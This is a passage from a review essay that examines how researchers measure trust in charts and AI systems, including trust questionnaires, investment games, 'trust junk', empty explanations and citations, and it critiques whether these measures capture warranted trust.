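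*Building and Eroding* (Crouser, Matoussi and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the data from Pandey's first experiment to see which readers gave high ratings. It used random forests, which combine many decision trees that each repeatedly split people or charts into more uniform groups. Visualisation literacy predicted ratings better than any other reader characteristic. People who scored above 6 out of 12 on the literacy test typically trusted charts more than those who scored below 6.

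That could be good or bad for calibration. If half the charts were sound and half misleading, skilled readers who could tell them apart would trust the sound ones more and the misleading ones less, so their average rating might not be high. A higher average would suggest that they trusted charts in general, perhaps because they understood them. Crouser's team acknowledge that they did not check whether the charts people trusted were reliable.

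Crouser and colleagues' results on education have the same gap. People with a high school diploma or a doctorate tended to trust charts less than average, while people with degrees in between tended to trust them more, especially if their literacy scores were low. Crouser and colleagues suggest that some education combined with poor chart-reading skills may lead to over-confidence. This is plausible, but showing over-confidence would require evidence that people trusted the charts more than the charts deserved.

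The reanalysis also casts some doubt on how separate the five dimensions are. Where their ratings differed from the average, about 30 per cent of participants were always above it or always below it. Only 12 per cent were high on one dimension and low on another. Some people may simply trust charts more. Others may tend to agree with any statement they read, which would give them high scores throughout because all five of Pandey's statements are positive.

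### Thoughts and feelings, data and display

*Vistrust*, by Elhamdadi and colleagues, divides trust in two ways. The first division, taken from research on trust between colleagues, separates cognitive trust, which rests on evidence and reasoning, from affective trust, which rests on feelings. The second separates trust in the data from trust in the display. Within these divisions, the framework has 11 antecedents, judgements that come before trust and may produce it.

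| | Data | Display |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | Accuracy, being up to date, coverage, clarity | Accuracy, clarity, usability |
| Affective | Feelings about the data or their source; ethical handling | Aesthetics; absence of any intention to mislead |

Dividing trust into dimensions allows for mixed reactions. Someone may understand a chart of Covid deaths and still distrust it because the topic upsets them. But the line between thought and feeling depends on the reader. One person may see a chart's clarity as an aid to understanding, and another as part of its beauty.

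To test the framework, the team analysed responses from 543 people in the US. Each person saw one interactive bar or line chart, which was simple, moderately complex or complex. After 15 seconds with the chart, participants moved sliders between pairs of words such as "ugly" and "pretty". They then took a tour of the chart, answered questions about its content and rated a series of statements. They had to assume that they trusted the data when rating the display, and disregard the display when rating the data. Each set of ratings ended with an overall statement, "I trust this visualization" or "I trust this data".

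The team used linear regression to find which antecedents predicted ratings of overall trust. Each slope in the table is the expected rise in overall trust when a person rates that statement one point higher and everything else in the model stays the same.

| Overall rating | Statement | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the display | It transparently includes all important elements of the data | 0.24 |
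| Trust in the display | I like it | 0.23 |
| Trust in the display | It is easy to understand | 0.14 |
| Trust in the data | The data are accurate | 0.56 |
| Trust in the data | I understand their meaning well | 0.19 |
| Trust in the data | They are complete | 0.11 |
| Trust in the data | The source was clearly displayed | 0.07 |

Liking a display predicted trust in it about as well as believing that it left out nothing important. Perceived accuracy was the best predictor of trust in the data, but participants had no way to check the data. The regression therefore relates one opinion to another, and doesn't show that more accurate data would have received more trust. It also doesn't prove that the antecedents cause trust, because people who already trust a chart may rate everything about it more favourably.

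One feature of the experiment does reveal something about warranted trust, although the team included it to test whether opinions about Covid affected the results. Half the participants saw charts of Covid data, and the other half saw the same data relabelled as crop diseases in Croatia. The team told the second group about the relabelling at the end.

Participants rated the data as significantly more trustworthy when the labels said Covid. The Covid labels were true and the crop labels were false, so they were right to do so. But they had no evidence of this, and their comments suggest that they trusted the Covid data because they knew the topic. If the numbers had described Croatian crops, the same habit would have led them to trust the false chart more. An analyst who compared only trust scores and accuracy would have mistaken familiarity for good judgement.

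Complexity also lowered trust in the data, although the complex charts showed six categories and the simple ones only two. People who saw a complex chart agreed less that the source was clearly displayed, even though every chart displayed it equally clearly. Elhamdadi and colleagues think the extra detail may have made people overlook it. The result also suggests that participants could not fully disregard the visual display when they rated the data.

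### From 113 statements to three factors

Pandey's and Elhamdadi's teams chose their dimensions from theory and then collected ratings. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Do You “Trust” This Visualization?*, set out to derive the dimensions from the ratings. They gathered statements from research on trust in people, organisations, online firms and visualisations, and rewrote them to fit charts. For instance, they turned "Amazon is fair in its conduct of customer transactions" into several statements, including one that the chart's creator is fair in collecting data. The pool contained 92 statements about visualisations and 21 about the respondent's own character, the latter taken from a test of people's general tendency to trust and to be trustworthy.

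The team then needed charts that would draw out a wide range of answers. In a pilot study, people rated their trust in the design, data and creator of charts from a set of 40. The team picked out the charts with the highest and lowest ratings, then looked for those where the three kinds of trust differed most and least. This left 13 charts. Some scored high or low on all three kinds of trust, while others had mixed ratings, such as high trust in the design but low trust in the data. Wang and colleagues stressed that the pilot was not meant to evaluate how trustworthy the charts actually were.

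In the main study, each participant studied one of the 13 charts, wrote down its main message and rated all 113 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). The statements included six pairs of opposites, such as "I like this visualization" and "I dislike this visualization". The team excluded anyone who answered three or more pairs inconsistently or failed other checks, which left 226 of the 270 participants.

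An exploratory factor analysis sorted the statements into groups. The team compared solutions with between one and 20 factors. Going up to three improved the fit a great deal, while further factors added little, so they settled on three:

| Factor | Number of statements | Example | Loading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the information | 72 | "I trust this data." | 0.93 |
| Clarity and usability | 18 | "I find this visualization easy to understand." | 0.88 |
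| The respondent's general tendency to trust | 20 | "Have a good word for everyone" | 0.65 |

The remaining three statements did not load on any factor. Only two factors concern the chart, and they correlate at 0.56, so they share about 31 per cent of their variation. People who find a chart clear therefore tend to believe its information too, but the two judgements are far from identical. Because each person rated a single chart, the correlation combines differences between people with differences between charts. Some of the correlation may arise because certain charts were both clear and believable. It does not establish whether clarity made people believe the information.

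### Five dimensions, two or one

Wang and colleagues included all five of Pandey's statements in their pool, so their factor analysis also tests the earlier scale. Credibility (0.90), reliability (0.82) and confidence (0.74) load on one factor, trust in the information, while clarity (0.59) and familiarity (0.42) load on another, clarity and usability. A researcher who reports five separate scores may therefore be measuring only two things.

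Clarity and familiarity were the two dimensions that matched the trust rankings in Pandey's second experiment, but in Wang's data, statements that use the word "trust" group with statements about the information. The difference may come from the task. Someone who ranks six charts can easily compare how readable they are, but someone who spends several minutes on one chart has more reason to think about where the data came from.

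Elhamdadi's divisions were not fully supported either. "The data in this visualization is accurate", a cognitive statement, and "The data in this visualization is unbiased and trustworthy", an affective one, load on the same factor. So do most statements about the honesty and skill of the chart's creator, and Wang and colleagues conclude that readers do not separate the creator from the data. Statements about liking the chart group with statements about finding it easy to understand. Readers mainly distinguished between whether to believe a chart and how easy it was to use.

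Factor analysis cannot prove that the finer distinctions are meaningless, because two different qualities will look like one if they usually occur together. If every honest creator in the sample had accurate data and every dishonest one had false data, honesty and accuracy would load on the same factor, even though honest people can make mistakes.

The number of factors also depends on which statements researchers include and how they decide whether to keep a factor. In *Measuring trust in maps*, Prestby (2024) used exploratory and confirmatory factor analysis to develop a scale called MAPTRUST. Prestby found that a single factor, covering truthfulness and reliability, could explain trust in maps, and dropped two others, for bias and appearance, because they explained too little. People rate a map on 12 adjectives, including "accurate", "honest", "fair" and "reliable". None of the 12 is about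 clarity or ease of use, so an honest map that is hard to read could score well.

A recent experiment with this scale shows how hard it is to interpret a change in trust. In *The Impact of Uncertainty Visualization on Trust in Thematic Maps*, Srivastava, Lei and colleagues (2026) had 161 people rate maps on topics such as health and crime. One group saw ordinary maps, and the other saw maps whose symbols were fuzzier where the estimates were less certain because they came from smaller or more variable samples. Showing uncertainty generally lowered trust, and more uncertainty lowered it further, although maps with mostly low uncertainty scored about the same as ordinary ones.

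The drop was largest for adjectives about accuracy and smaller for those about dependability, such as "honest" and "fair". Srivastava and colleagues conclude that readers doubted the data more than the mapmaker's integrity. That seems a sensible reaction to a map that shows its estimates are uncertain. Leaving the uncertainty out would have produced higher trust scores, but the lower scores may well have been better calibrated.

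### How the final items were chosen

To turn 113 statements into a short questionnaire, Wang and colleagues looked at the factor loading of each statement about the charts and at its discriminability, which is how well it distinguished between charts that people perceived as more or less trustworthy. For each of the two factors about the chart, they kept one positive and one negative statement. For clarity and usability, respondents rate whether the chart is easy to understand and whether it is difficult to use. For trust in the information, they rate "I trust this data" and a statement that they are sceptical about what the chart tells them.

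Four optional statements about the respondent, such as "Respect others" and "Avoid contacts with others", help researchers account for differences in how trusting people are. The team chose these statements by their loadings alone, because a person's character does not depend on the chart.

Discriminability in this sense differs from discrimination, the ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones. A hypothetical example shows how far apart they can be. Suppose that a team has four charts, and that people trust the polished ones and distrust the plain ones, whatever the figures. The team tries out two statements, A and B, with these average ratings:

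| Chart | Figures | Statement A | Statement B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polished | Correct | 5.2 | 4.8 |
| Polished | Invented | 5.0 | 2.6 |
| Plain | Correct | 2.4 | 4.6 |
| Plain | Invented | 2.2 | 2.4 |

Statement A separates the trusted charts from the distrusted ones by 2.8 points, and statement B by only 0.2. A team that wants to distinguish high from low perceived trust would therefore keep A and drop B. But B separates correct figures from invented ones by 2.2 points, compared with 0.2 for A, so the team would lose the statement it could have used to detect a false chart.

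Nothing suggests that Wang's team made such an unlucky choice. People's trust may have followed accuracy quite well across the 13 charts, in which case statements that separate trusted charts from distrusted ones would also separate accurate charts from inaccurate ones. But the team didn't use accuracy to choose the charts or the statements, so the high discriminability of "I trust this data" is not evidence that people agree with it more when the data are right.

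Many definitions describe trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, but the final list contains no statements about risk. The original pool included several about danger or taking a chance. "I am taking a chance interacting with this visualization" was one of the three statements that did not load on any factor. A version about making a decision loaded on trust in the information, but only at −0.49, and it is not in the final list. The negative sign means that people who saw more risk reported less trust. But if trust requires risk, as Jacovi and Miller argue, a person can see a serious risk and still trust.

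The setting may explain the weak results. Participants were looking at a chart in an online survey and stood to lose nothing if it was wrong, so it's hard to see what risk they were taking. A patient looking at a chart of survival rates might answer differently. The final questionnaire can therefore be a good summary of how people judge charts in low-stakes settings but miss part of what trust means in high-stakes ones.

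To calculate a score, researchers reverse the two negative items and average all four:

score = [understand + (7 − difficult) + (7 − sceptical) + trust] / 4

The four items have an internal consistency of 0.79 (McDonald's omega), and the team later compared scores with how people divided money between two advisers. But half the score depends on how easy the chart is to use. Suppose Priya and Lena see the same very clear chart, whose figures are invented. Priya realises this and rejects them completely, while Lena believes the chart. Sam struggles with a dense scientific chart but correctly trusts its data.

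| Reader | Easy to understand | Difficult to use | Sceptical | Trusts the data | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | 6 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Sam | 1 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 3.5 |
| Lena | 6 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 6 |

Priya and Sam both judged the data correctly, and both score exactly at the midpoint. Lena, who believed the fake chart, gets the highest possible score. Wang and colleagues recommend scoring the two factors separately for some purposes, which here would show that Priya rejected the data and Sam accepted them. A researcher would still need to know which chart was fake to tell that Priya and Sam were right and Lena was wrong.

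## Whether visualisation trust scores predict behaviour

People may say they trust a chart and then not act on it. Visualisation researchers have often measured only what people intend to do. In *Vistrust*, for example, Elhamdadi and colleagues asked people whether they would use a chart in daily life or share it with friends and family. People who liked the chart and thought it left out nothing important were more likely to say yes to both. A few teams have measured behaviour, using a method from experimental economics in which people show how much they trust someone by how much money they hand over.

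### The trust game

In the classic trust game, two strangers play anonymously. One of them, the trustor, gets $10 and can send any part of it to the other, the trustee. The experimenter triples whatever the trustor sends, and the trustee can return any share of the tripled amount or keep it all. If the trustor sends s dollars and the trustee returns a fraction q, the trustor ends up with:

10 − s + 3qs

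Sending money therefore pays only if the trustee returns more than a third of what they receive. A trustor who sends all $10 ends up with $15 if the trustee returns half, and with nothing if the trustee keeps everything. A purely selfish trustee would return nothing, so a trustor who expected selfishness would send nothing. In practice people send a substantial amount, and economists treat that amount as a measure of trust.

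The trust game does not measure trust alone, as Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi (2019) explain in *Trust Games and Beyond*, a review of the method. In one experiment, people sent an average of $5.97 in the ordinary game and $3.63 when the recipient could not return anything, so much of the money may have been a gift. Fear of betrayal also affects how people play. In another experiment, players took the risk in 49 per cent of rounds when a person had decided whether to repay them, and in 63 per cent when a computer had decided at random. In a third, however, people were more willing to gamble on a person than on an equivalent lottery. Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi warn that versions of the game without a social side may measure something unrelated to trust. They also find mixed evidence on whether survey questions about trust predict how much people send, even in the ordinary game.

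A chart cannot be the trustee in a trust game, because it can't receive money or choose whether to return it. Wang and colleagues add that information flows only one way, from the chart to the reader, and that a chart does harm by misleading people into bad decisions. *How Do We Measure Trust in Visual Data Communication?*, which proposed using trust games in visualisation research, acknowledges that players would need a reason to invest in a chart. It suggests one version in which readers use the information in the chart to decide how much to invest, and another in which they bet on whether the chart will lead a hypothetical viewer to make a decision. The second version may not measure the reader's own trust, because someone who sees through a misleading chart but expects other people to believe it should bet heavily on it.

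### Scatterplots that are harder to read

The same paper proposed a second measure, processing fluency, which is how quickly and accurately people take in what they see. Psychologists have linked fluency to trust. In one trust game, people sent more money to players whose usernames were easy to pronounce. If fluency and trust were linked closely enough for charts, researchers could measure how easily people read a chart instead of asking whether they trust it.

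Elhamdadi, Padilla and Xiong (2022) tested both ideas in *Using Processing Fluency as a Metric of Trust in Scatterplot Visualizations*. In their first experiment, 612 people each saw seven scatterplots of ticket prices. One was ordinary, and the other six were "camouflaged" in different ways, such as blurring the points, adding gridlines or stretching the axes. Participants estimated what percentage of the tickets fell within a price range and rated how much effort this took. Their estimates were slightly worse for the camouflaged charts, but neither this difference (p = 0.096) nor the difference in effort was statistically significant. The experiment therefore did not establish that the camouflage made the charts less fluent.

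In the second experiment, 624 people imagined they had tickets to sell for an event. They divided the tickets between two consulting companies, one that presented its strategy with an ordinary scatterplot and one that used a camouflaged scatterplot. They then rated each company's trustworthiness on a seven-point scale. On average, the company with the ordinary scatterplot received 51.81 per cent of the tickets and a rating of 3.89, and the company with the camouflaged scatterplot received 48.18 per cent and a rating of 3.68.

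Both differences are small, and the evidence for the difference in tickets is weaker than reported. Elhamdadi and colleagues give a p-value of 0.0044, but their test treats the two shares as if they came from different people. Each person's shares add up to 100 per cent, so one determines the other. Testing whether the ordinary chart's average share differs from 50 per cent gives a p-value of about 0.04.

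It is also unclear whether fluency caused the differences, because the second experiment did not measure it. One form of camouflage moved the points by 20 units along each axis, so participants in that condition saw different data as well as a less readable chart. Elhamdadi's 2025 dissertation, *Calibrating Trust in Visualization through the Manipulation of Visual Complexity*, still listed the effect of fluency on trusting behaviour as proposed work.

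The experiment did match each person's ratings with that person's own choices. If a company received 10 percentage points more of someone's tickets, that person's trust rating for it was about 0.27 points higher. However, participants rated the companies immediately after dividing the tickets, so some may have chosen ratings that justified what they had just done.

*Vistrust* raises the further objection that investments in the ticket game also reflect what the reader thinks of the underlying data. One company's chart showed profit rising with the ticket price, and the other's showed it falling. Someone who believed cheap tickets sell best would have preferred the second company however its chart looked. The team varied which data appeared in which style, so these preferences should roughly cancel out in the averages, but they still affect each person's allocation. In an extreme case, a reader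 who completely trusts a chart showing that a company is about to go bankrupt should invest nothing in it, and a researcher would mistake this for distrust.

### Dividing money and seeds between two advisers

Wang's team used a different game to validate their four-item scale, which combines trust in a chart's information with how easy the chart is to use. They asked people to invest in an adviser who uses a dashboard (a screen of charts and figures) rather than in what the dashboard shows. This partly avoids the objection in *Vistrust*, because a dashboard full of bad news can still help an adviser make good decisions.

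They recruited 83 people and assigned each to one of two games. In the financial game, participants divided $10,000 between two advisers. Adviser A used a dashboard from the investment research firm Morningstar, and adviser B used one from Finviz, a stock-screening site. In the agricultural game, participants divided 100,000 crop seeds between two farmers who used different dashboards of farm data. Participants saw a screenshot of each dashboard and moved a slider to split the money or seeds. They told participants that their pay would rise with the returns on the advisers' decisions. Nine people failed a check on which adviser they had favoured, which left 37 in each game.

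Another 80 people, 40 for each scenario, read the same instructions and rated both dashboards on the trust scale, which runs from 1 to 6.

| Game | Share given to A | 95% confidence interval | Trust score for A | Trust score for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 65.78% | 59.06–72.51% | 4.24 | 2.60 |
| Seeds | 60.16% | 50.94–69.38% | 4.47 | 3.29 |

In both games, the dashboard with the higher average trust score received the larger average share. Wang and colleagues conclude that the scale has criterion validity and can predict "trust-related behaviors in real-world decision contexts".

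### Group averages and individual choices

The team used separate groups so that people would not adjust their trust ratings to fit their investments, or the reverse. This removes a weakness of the scatterplot study, but the analysis therefore never compares anyone's trust score with their own choice. The 80 raters later divided the money or seeds too, but the team left those answers out for the same reason.

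A made-up example shows what group averages can hide. Suppose that four people rate both dashboards and then divide their money, and consider two ways in which they might do so:

| Person | Score for A minus score for B | Share given to A, pattern 1 | Share given to A, pattern 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 50% | 80% |
| Ben | 1 | 60% | 70% |
| Carla | 2 | 70% | 60% |
| Dev | 3 | 80% | 50% |
| Average | 1.5 | 65% | 65% |

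In pattern 1, the trust scores predict everyone's choices perfectly. In pattern 2, the more someone prefers A on the questionnaire, the less money they give it. Pattern 2 is unlikely, but the validation compares only averages, which are the same in both patterns.

There are also only two pairs of dashboards. If trust scores were unrelated to investment, the higher-scoring dashboard would still have attracted more money in both pairs one time in four. The large samples make it fairly certain that people preferred A in each pair, but they don't reduce that one-in-four chance. The gap in trust scores and A's lead in investment were both larger in the financial game, but the two confidence intervals for A's share overlap so much that this adds little evidence of a link.

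The games also don't show which part of the score predicts investment. Dashboard A scored higher on all four items in both games, so people may have favoured it because they believed its data, found it easier to use, or both. The dashboards came from different companies and contained different information, and either difference could have raised both the trust scores and the investments.

Evidence about individuals exists for a different questionnaire. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, asked 520 people in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000. Participants decided how much of it an online bank's adviser should invest, then completed a trust questionnaire with items such as "I can depend on [the advisor]". The adviser was an AI for most participants and a human for the rest. Trust scores correlated at 0.46 with the amounts invested, which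 corresponds to about 21 per cent of the variation in those amounts. In normally distributed data, a correlation of this size would mean that about 65 per cent of people with above-average trust also invest more than average. This is useful for studying groups but poor for predicting what one person will do. The money was imaginary and people chose the amount just before they answered the questionnaire, so the true link may be weaker.

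The study also compared an AI adviser presented with no information about its quality, one with a certificate from a well-known testing agency, and one that the bank described as mathematically proven to work correctly. Average trust was 3.16, 3.06 and 3.04 out of 5, respectively, and neither trust nor investment differed significantly between the advisers. Trust scores still predicted how much people invested, so a trust scale can have criterion validity for investment without measuring warranted trust.

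Participants in that study could also keep money back, and 5.6 per cent invested nothing. In Wang's games, people had to divide everything between the two advisers, so an even split could come from someone who trusted both or someone who trusted neither. In the financial game, dashboard B's average trust score of 2.60 was well below the scale's midpoint of 3.5, but adviser B still received about $3,400 of the average participant's $10,000. The games therefore test whether the scale predicts which dashboard people prefer, but not whether a particular score means people will rely on a dashboard at all.

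### No right way to divide the money

No adviser invested anything. Everyone received the same $1 bonus, and the team explained the design at the end. When they made their choice, people did not know the bonus was fixed, so the promise of higher pay may still have made them take it seriously. But the experiment produced no returns, and the team did not establish that either dashboard led to better decisions, so nobody's allocation was right or wrong.

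Suppose adviser A would have earned 8 per cent and adviser B 2 per cent. The average split in the financial game would then have earned about 5.9 per cent, compared with 5 per cent from an even split. If the returns were reversed, the same split would have earned only about 4.1 per cent. The trust scores and investments would be identical in both cases, even though preferring A would have raised people's return in one and lowered it in the other. Researchers would need a task with a known correct answer or a measured return to tell the two cases apart.

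The games therefore support a limited kind of criterion validity. If one of two designs has a clearly higher average trust score, people will probably favour it on average when they have to choose between them. This fits one use that Wang and colleagues recommend for trust scores, comparing how much people trust different designs. They also suggest using the scores to predict outcomes such as how well people remember health information. That would require evidence that people with higher scores behave differently from people with lower ones, and the games do not provide it.

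The team does not list this problem among the study's limits. They acknowledge that they tested only how people allocate resources in two investment scenarios, while people also use charts to learn and to form hypotheses. They used static images, and interactive charts may raise other questions of trust, such as whether the controls work as expected. They also note that each person made a single decision, whereas people using charts in real life often make a series of them. An investor who gets a quarterly report from each adviser can move money away from the one who keeps losing it, however good that adviser's dashboard looks.

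## How presentation raises trust when the system is no better

Wang's investment games could not show whether people preferred a dashboard for its design or its content. Researchers can separate the two by keeping the model fixed, changing only its presentation, and measuring whether trust changes. Any rise in trust then can't be due to a better model. Jacovi and Miller proposed the reverse experiment, in which the model changes.

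People can have good reason to trust a system more even when it hasn't improved. Someone who underestimates a good system may be right to trust it more after reading its test results, because a worse system would have had worse results. The experiment therefore tests for unwarranted trust most clearly when the added material doesn't help people judge the system at all.

### Trust junk

In *Trust Junk and Evil Knobs*, Wall, Matzen and colleagues (2024) use the term "trust junk" for a visualisation that raises trust without a meaningful connection to the underlying model or data. The term comes from "chart junk", needless decoration on a chart. Such decoration can make a chart easier to remember, and Wall's team accept that trust junk may have benefits too.

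They reviewed 65 papers and identified nine common claims about how design affects trust. They compare design choices to knobs. A designer who turns one up may help users to judge a system, confuse them by accident, or mislead them on purpose. Three of the claims show how this works:

| Design choice | Good outcome | Accidental harm | Deliberate misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting the model's accuracy | Users know what performance to expect | Users overlook errors or doubt their own judgement | The designer reports a false figure |
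| Showing where the model came from | Users understand the data and the analysis | A respected logo biases users | The logo suggests a reputable source that had no part in the work |
| Adding more views of the data | Users can examine the data from several sides | Users miss what matters | A mass of charts makes the analysis seem complete |

The framework organises earlier findings without testing them. Wall and colleagues drew the nine claims from 40 of the papers, keeping only those that reported an effect on trust, so the framework can't show how often such designs make no difference. They also found design choices that raised trust in one setting and lowered it in another.

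### A model that fails every Black man

*"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (Correll, Havens and Nourani, 2026) tested all three of these design choices on a model that nobody should trust. The data were records of 20,000 people who, between 1991 and 1997, took the bar exam that American lawyers must pass to practise. The model predicted that every Black man would fail and that everyone else would pass. It used only race and sex, not grades, test scores or anything else about the candidates.

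Correll's model is right 93.7 per cent of the time, but a model that passed everyone would be right 94.8 per cent of the time, because that is the share of candidates who passed. The difference is about 11 candidates in every 1,000. Since the two models differ only in their predictions for Black men, Correll's model must wrongly fail about 11 more Black men per 1,000 candidates than it rightly fails, which means that most of the Black men in the data passed.

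Participants reviewed eight candidates and judged whether each would pass. The Baseline group saw the candidate's profile, the model's prediction and some background on the model, including the prestigious university where its developers worked. The Model group also saw accuracy statistics. The Everything group saw all of this plus histograms of the candidate's scores and short profiles of three similar candidates.

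All the information was accurate, but none of it helped participants judge whether the model was fair. The profiles of similar candidates showed their real exam results instead of the model's predictions, which helped hide that the model would fail every Black man. The histograms covered features such as grades, which could suggest that the model used them.

| Measure | Baseline (28 people) | Model (27 people) | Everything (28 people) |
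|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the model | 69.5% (both groups together) | 69.5% (both groups together) | 82.6% |
| Share of participants' errors that followed the model | 75.3% (both groups together) | 75.3% (both groups together) | 89.3% |
| Trust score | 16.8 | 20.1 | 25.3 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 26.4 (both groups together) | 26.4 (both groups together) | 34.2 |
| Rating of the model as fair across race (1–7) | 3.9 | 4.8 | 4.8 |

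The Everything group followed the model on about one more candidate in every eight than the other groups did. A larger share of its errors were also ones where it had followed the model, but this doesn't mean that the group made more errors, because someone who always follows the model scores 100 per cent on this measure whether they make one error or five.

Extra information also made people less likely to notice the discrimination. In the Baseline group, 12 of the 28 participants mentioned a problem with race or gender, a higher share than in the other two groups. One participant wrote that the model was fair because "it has no racial or gender bias". Nobody worked out the rule. However, ratings of gender bias, overall bias and overall ethics didn't differ significantly between the groups.

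Trust ratings and reliance therefore rose together, although the model was as bad as before. A researcher could argue that the trust scale is valid because the group with the highest trust also agreed with the model most often. By that criterion the scale worked well, even though none of the extra trust was warranted.

With only 83 participants, the true difference in trust between the Everything and Baseline groups could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 14 points, based on the reported statistics. The Model group's trust score didn't differ significantly from either of the others, so accuracy statistics alone may have had little effect. The Everything group saw the histograms and the similar candidates together, so it's impossible to tell which mattered. No group saw a fair model, so the experiment can't show whether people would have trusted a fair model more.

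Correll's team adapted their trust scale from Hoffman's work on explainable AI rather than from a visualisation inventory such as Pandey's or Wang's. Scores on those inventories might have risen too, but the result would be harder to interpret. Both include questions about whether people believe a chart's data. Correll's charts showed real data, so a participant who strongly agreed that they believed it would have been right, even if they were completely wrong about the model.

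### Text, bar charts and warning labels

Presentation can also affect which of two models people choose. In *My Model is Unfair, Do People Even Care?* (2023), Gaba, Kaufman and colleagues asked people to choose between two models to invest with. One gave men and women the same return, while the other favoured one gender but had a higher average return. In one pair, the fair model returned 50 per cent to everyone, and the biased one returned 40 per cent to men and 80 per cent to women.

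In the first experiment, 1,326 people saw the returns in either a sentence or a bar chart. They chose the fair model 49.8 per cent of the time with text and 34.8 per cent with bars. Gaba's team suggest that written numbers make it easier to work out the gap between men and women, and that bars draw attention to the largest return.

A second experiment, with 410 people, slightly reversed this result. Participants chose the fair model 42.71 per cent of the time with bars and 40.95 per cent with text. Gaba and colleagues deny that the results conflict, because the first experiment covered many levels of bias and the second only two. If they are right, the advantage of text depends on the particular returns, so designers can't assume that text generally makes people choose fairer models. The reversal may also be due to chance. The team found it highly significant, but they treated thousands of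 resampled data points as independent observations.

A third experiment, with 209 people, added the warning "This robot is unfair to a specific gender" to the bar chart. Without the warning, people chose the fair model 38.0 per cent of the time. That share rose to 54.2 per cent when the warning was above the biased model, and fell to 25.4 per cent when it was wrongly above the fair one. The false warning changed people's choices almost as much as the true one, even though the bars beneath it showed equal returns for men and women.

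Someone who cared only about the average return should have chosen the biased model, so choosing it wasn't necessarily a mistake. Participants also received the same payment whichever model they chose. The experiments show that presentation affects which model people prefer, but only the false warning clearly gave them a bad reason to prefer one.

### Explanations and citations without content

Some explanations contain no information. Researchers call these "placebic", after a 1978 experiment by Langer and colleagues in which an experimenter asked people at a library's copying machine for permission to go first. When the favour was small, 60 per cent agreed without being given a reason, 94 per cent agreed if the experimenter claimed to be in a rush, and 93 per cent agreed if the only reason was that the experimenter had to make copies.

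*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) tested for the same effect in a mock nutrition app. Thirty people used the app to plan meals for a mother who disliked salad, and it recommended a salad for lunch. Ten people got no explanations, ten got real ones, and ten got empty ones, such as that the app needed certain details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". Trust ratings were similar for real and empty explanations, and mostly lower with none. Four people in each explanation group chose the salad, compared with none in the group without explanations. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large between two groups of ten about 9 per cent of the time.

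A larger experiment tested whether people learned from such explanations. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, taught 189 people to choose the best age to claim Social Security, the US state pension. An empty explanation might say that claiming at 70 pays the most in the long run, while a useful one would add that the person is likely to live long and so should wait for larger monthly payments. In a later test without help, people who had seen useful explanations were wrong by an average of 2.52 years, compared with 3.05 years after empty explanations and 2.87 after none. Yet people were equally satisfied with the AI whether its explanations were useful or empty.

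This is a reason to be cautious about questionnaires, although Shymanski and colleagues measured satisfaction rather than trust. In their study, people given empty explanations were no more satisfied with their practice session than people given none, which suggests that not just any explanation raises satisfaction.

Other experiments found no placebo effect either. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), explanations never raised people's reported trust, and they lowered it for the most accurate classifier, which was right 97 per cent of the time. People distrusted a classifier that was right only 3 per cent of the time, whatever explanation they saw. They labelled the items themselves, so they could probably notice its errors. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues gave people plausible but unfaithful explanations of an AI's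 predictions about which Eurovision songs had won. Fewer people followed the AI when they saw these explanations.

Poor explanations can also make people trust a good system too little. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to humans.

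The evidence that citations raise trust is stronger. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed AI search answers to a representative sample of 4,927 Americans, keeping the wording of the answers fixed. Reference links raised trust just as much when they were broken or invented as when they were valid. Highlighting passages where the AI had low confidence lowered trust, even when high-confidence passages were also highlighted. A general explanation of how AI search works had no effect on average.

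In another experiment, the quality of citations did affect trust somewhat. For *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot their own questions. Random citations raised trust, but less than relevant ones did. Participants checked the citations for only 193 of 1,976 answers, and when they checked random ones, they trusted the answer no more than one without citations. Citations can be good evidence, but most people trusted cited answers more without checking whether the citations supported them.

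### The same number of errors in a different order

Presentation also includes the order in which people see a system's outputs. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) asked 364 people to imagine they were either military operators looking for threats or social media moderators protecting children. Each person saw an AI classify 14 images. Some saw no errors, and the rest saw one false alarm, either severe or mild, which came first, last or at a random point.

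All the systems that made an error were right on 13 of 14 images, but participants didn't trust them equally. Average trust was 2.72 out of 5 after a severe error on the last image and 3.35 after a mild one. One participant said the AI "'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one".

That reaction seems reasonable. A severe false alarm can do more damage than a mild one, so two systems with the same accuracy may not be equally trustworthy. Differences in trust based on when an error occurs are harder to justify, because unless the system is changing, an error counts the same whether it comes first or last in a record of 14 images. Average trust was 3.01 when the error came last and 3.11 when it came first.

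This difference is small, and the evidence for an effect of timing is weak. When Freel and colleagues left out the people who had seen no errors, timing was only just significant (p = 0.047), and the combined effect of timing and severity was no longer significant (p = 0.08). The significant differences they list between individual conditions all come from the military scenario, and are between a severe late error and either a mild error or none. The list doesn't include a difference between a severe error at the end and the same error at the start, which is the most direct test of timing.

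Freel's team still warn that designers could arrange outputs so that the last ones shown are good. A product demonstration with one failure would have the same accuracy wherever the failure came, but viewers might get a better impression if it came early rather than last.

### When clarity is a fair cue

A defender of visualisation trust scales could reply that clarity is often a sensible reason to trust a chart. People who take care over their charts may also take care over their data, and a clear chart makes errors easier to spot.

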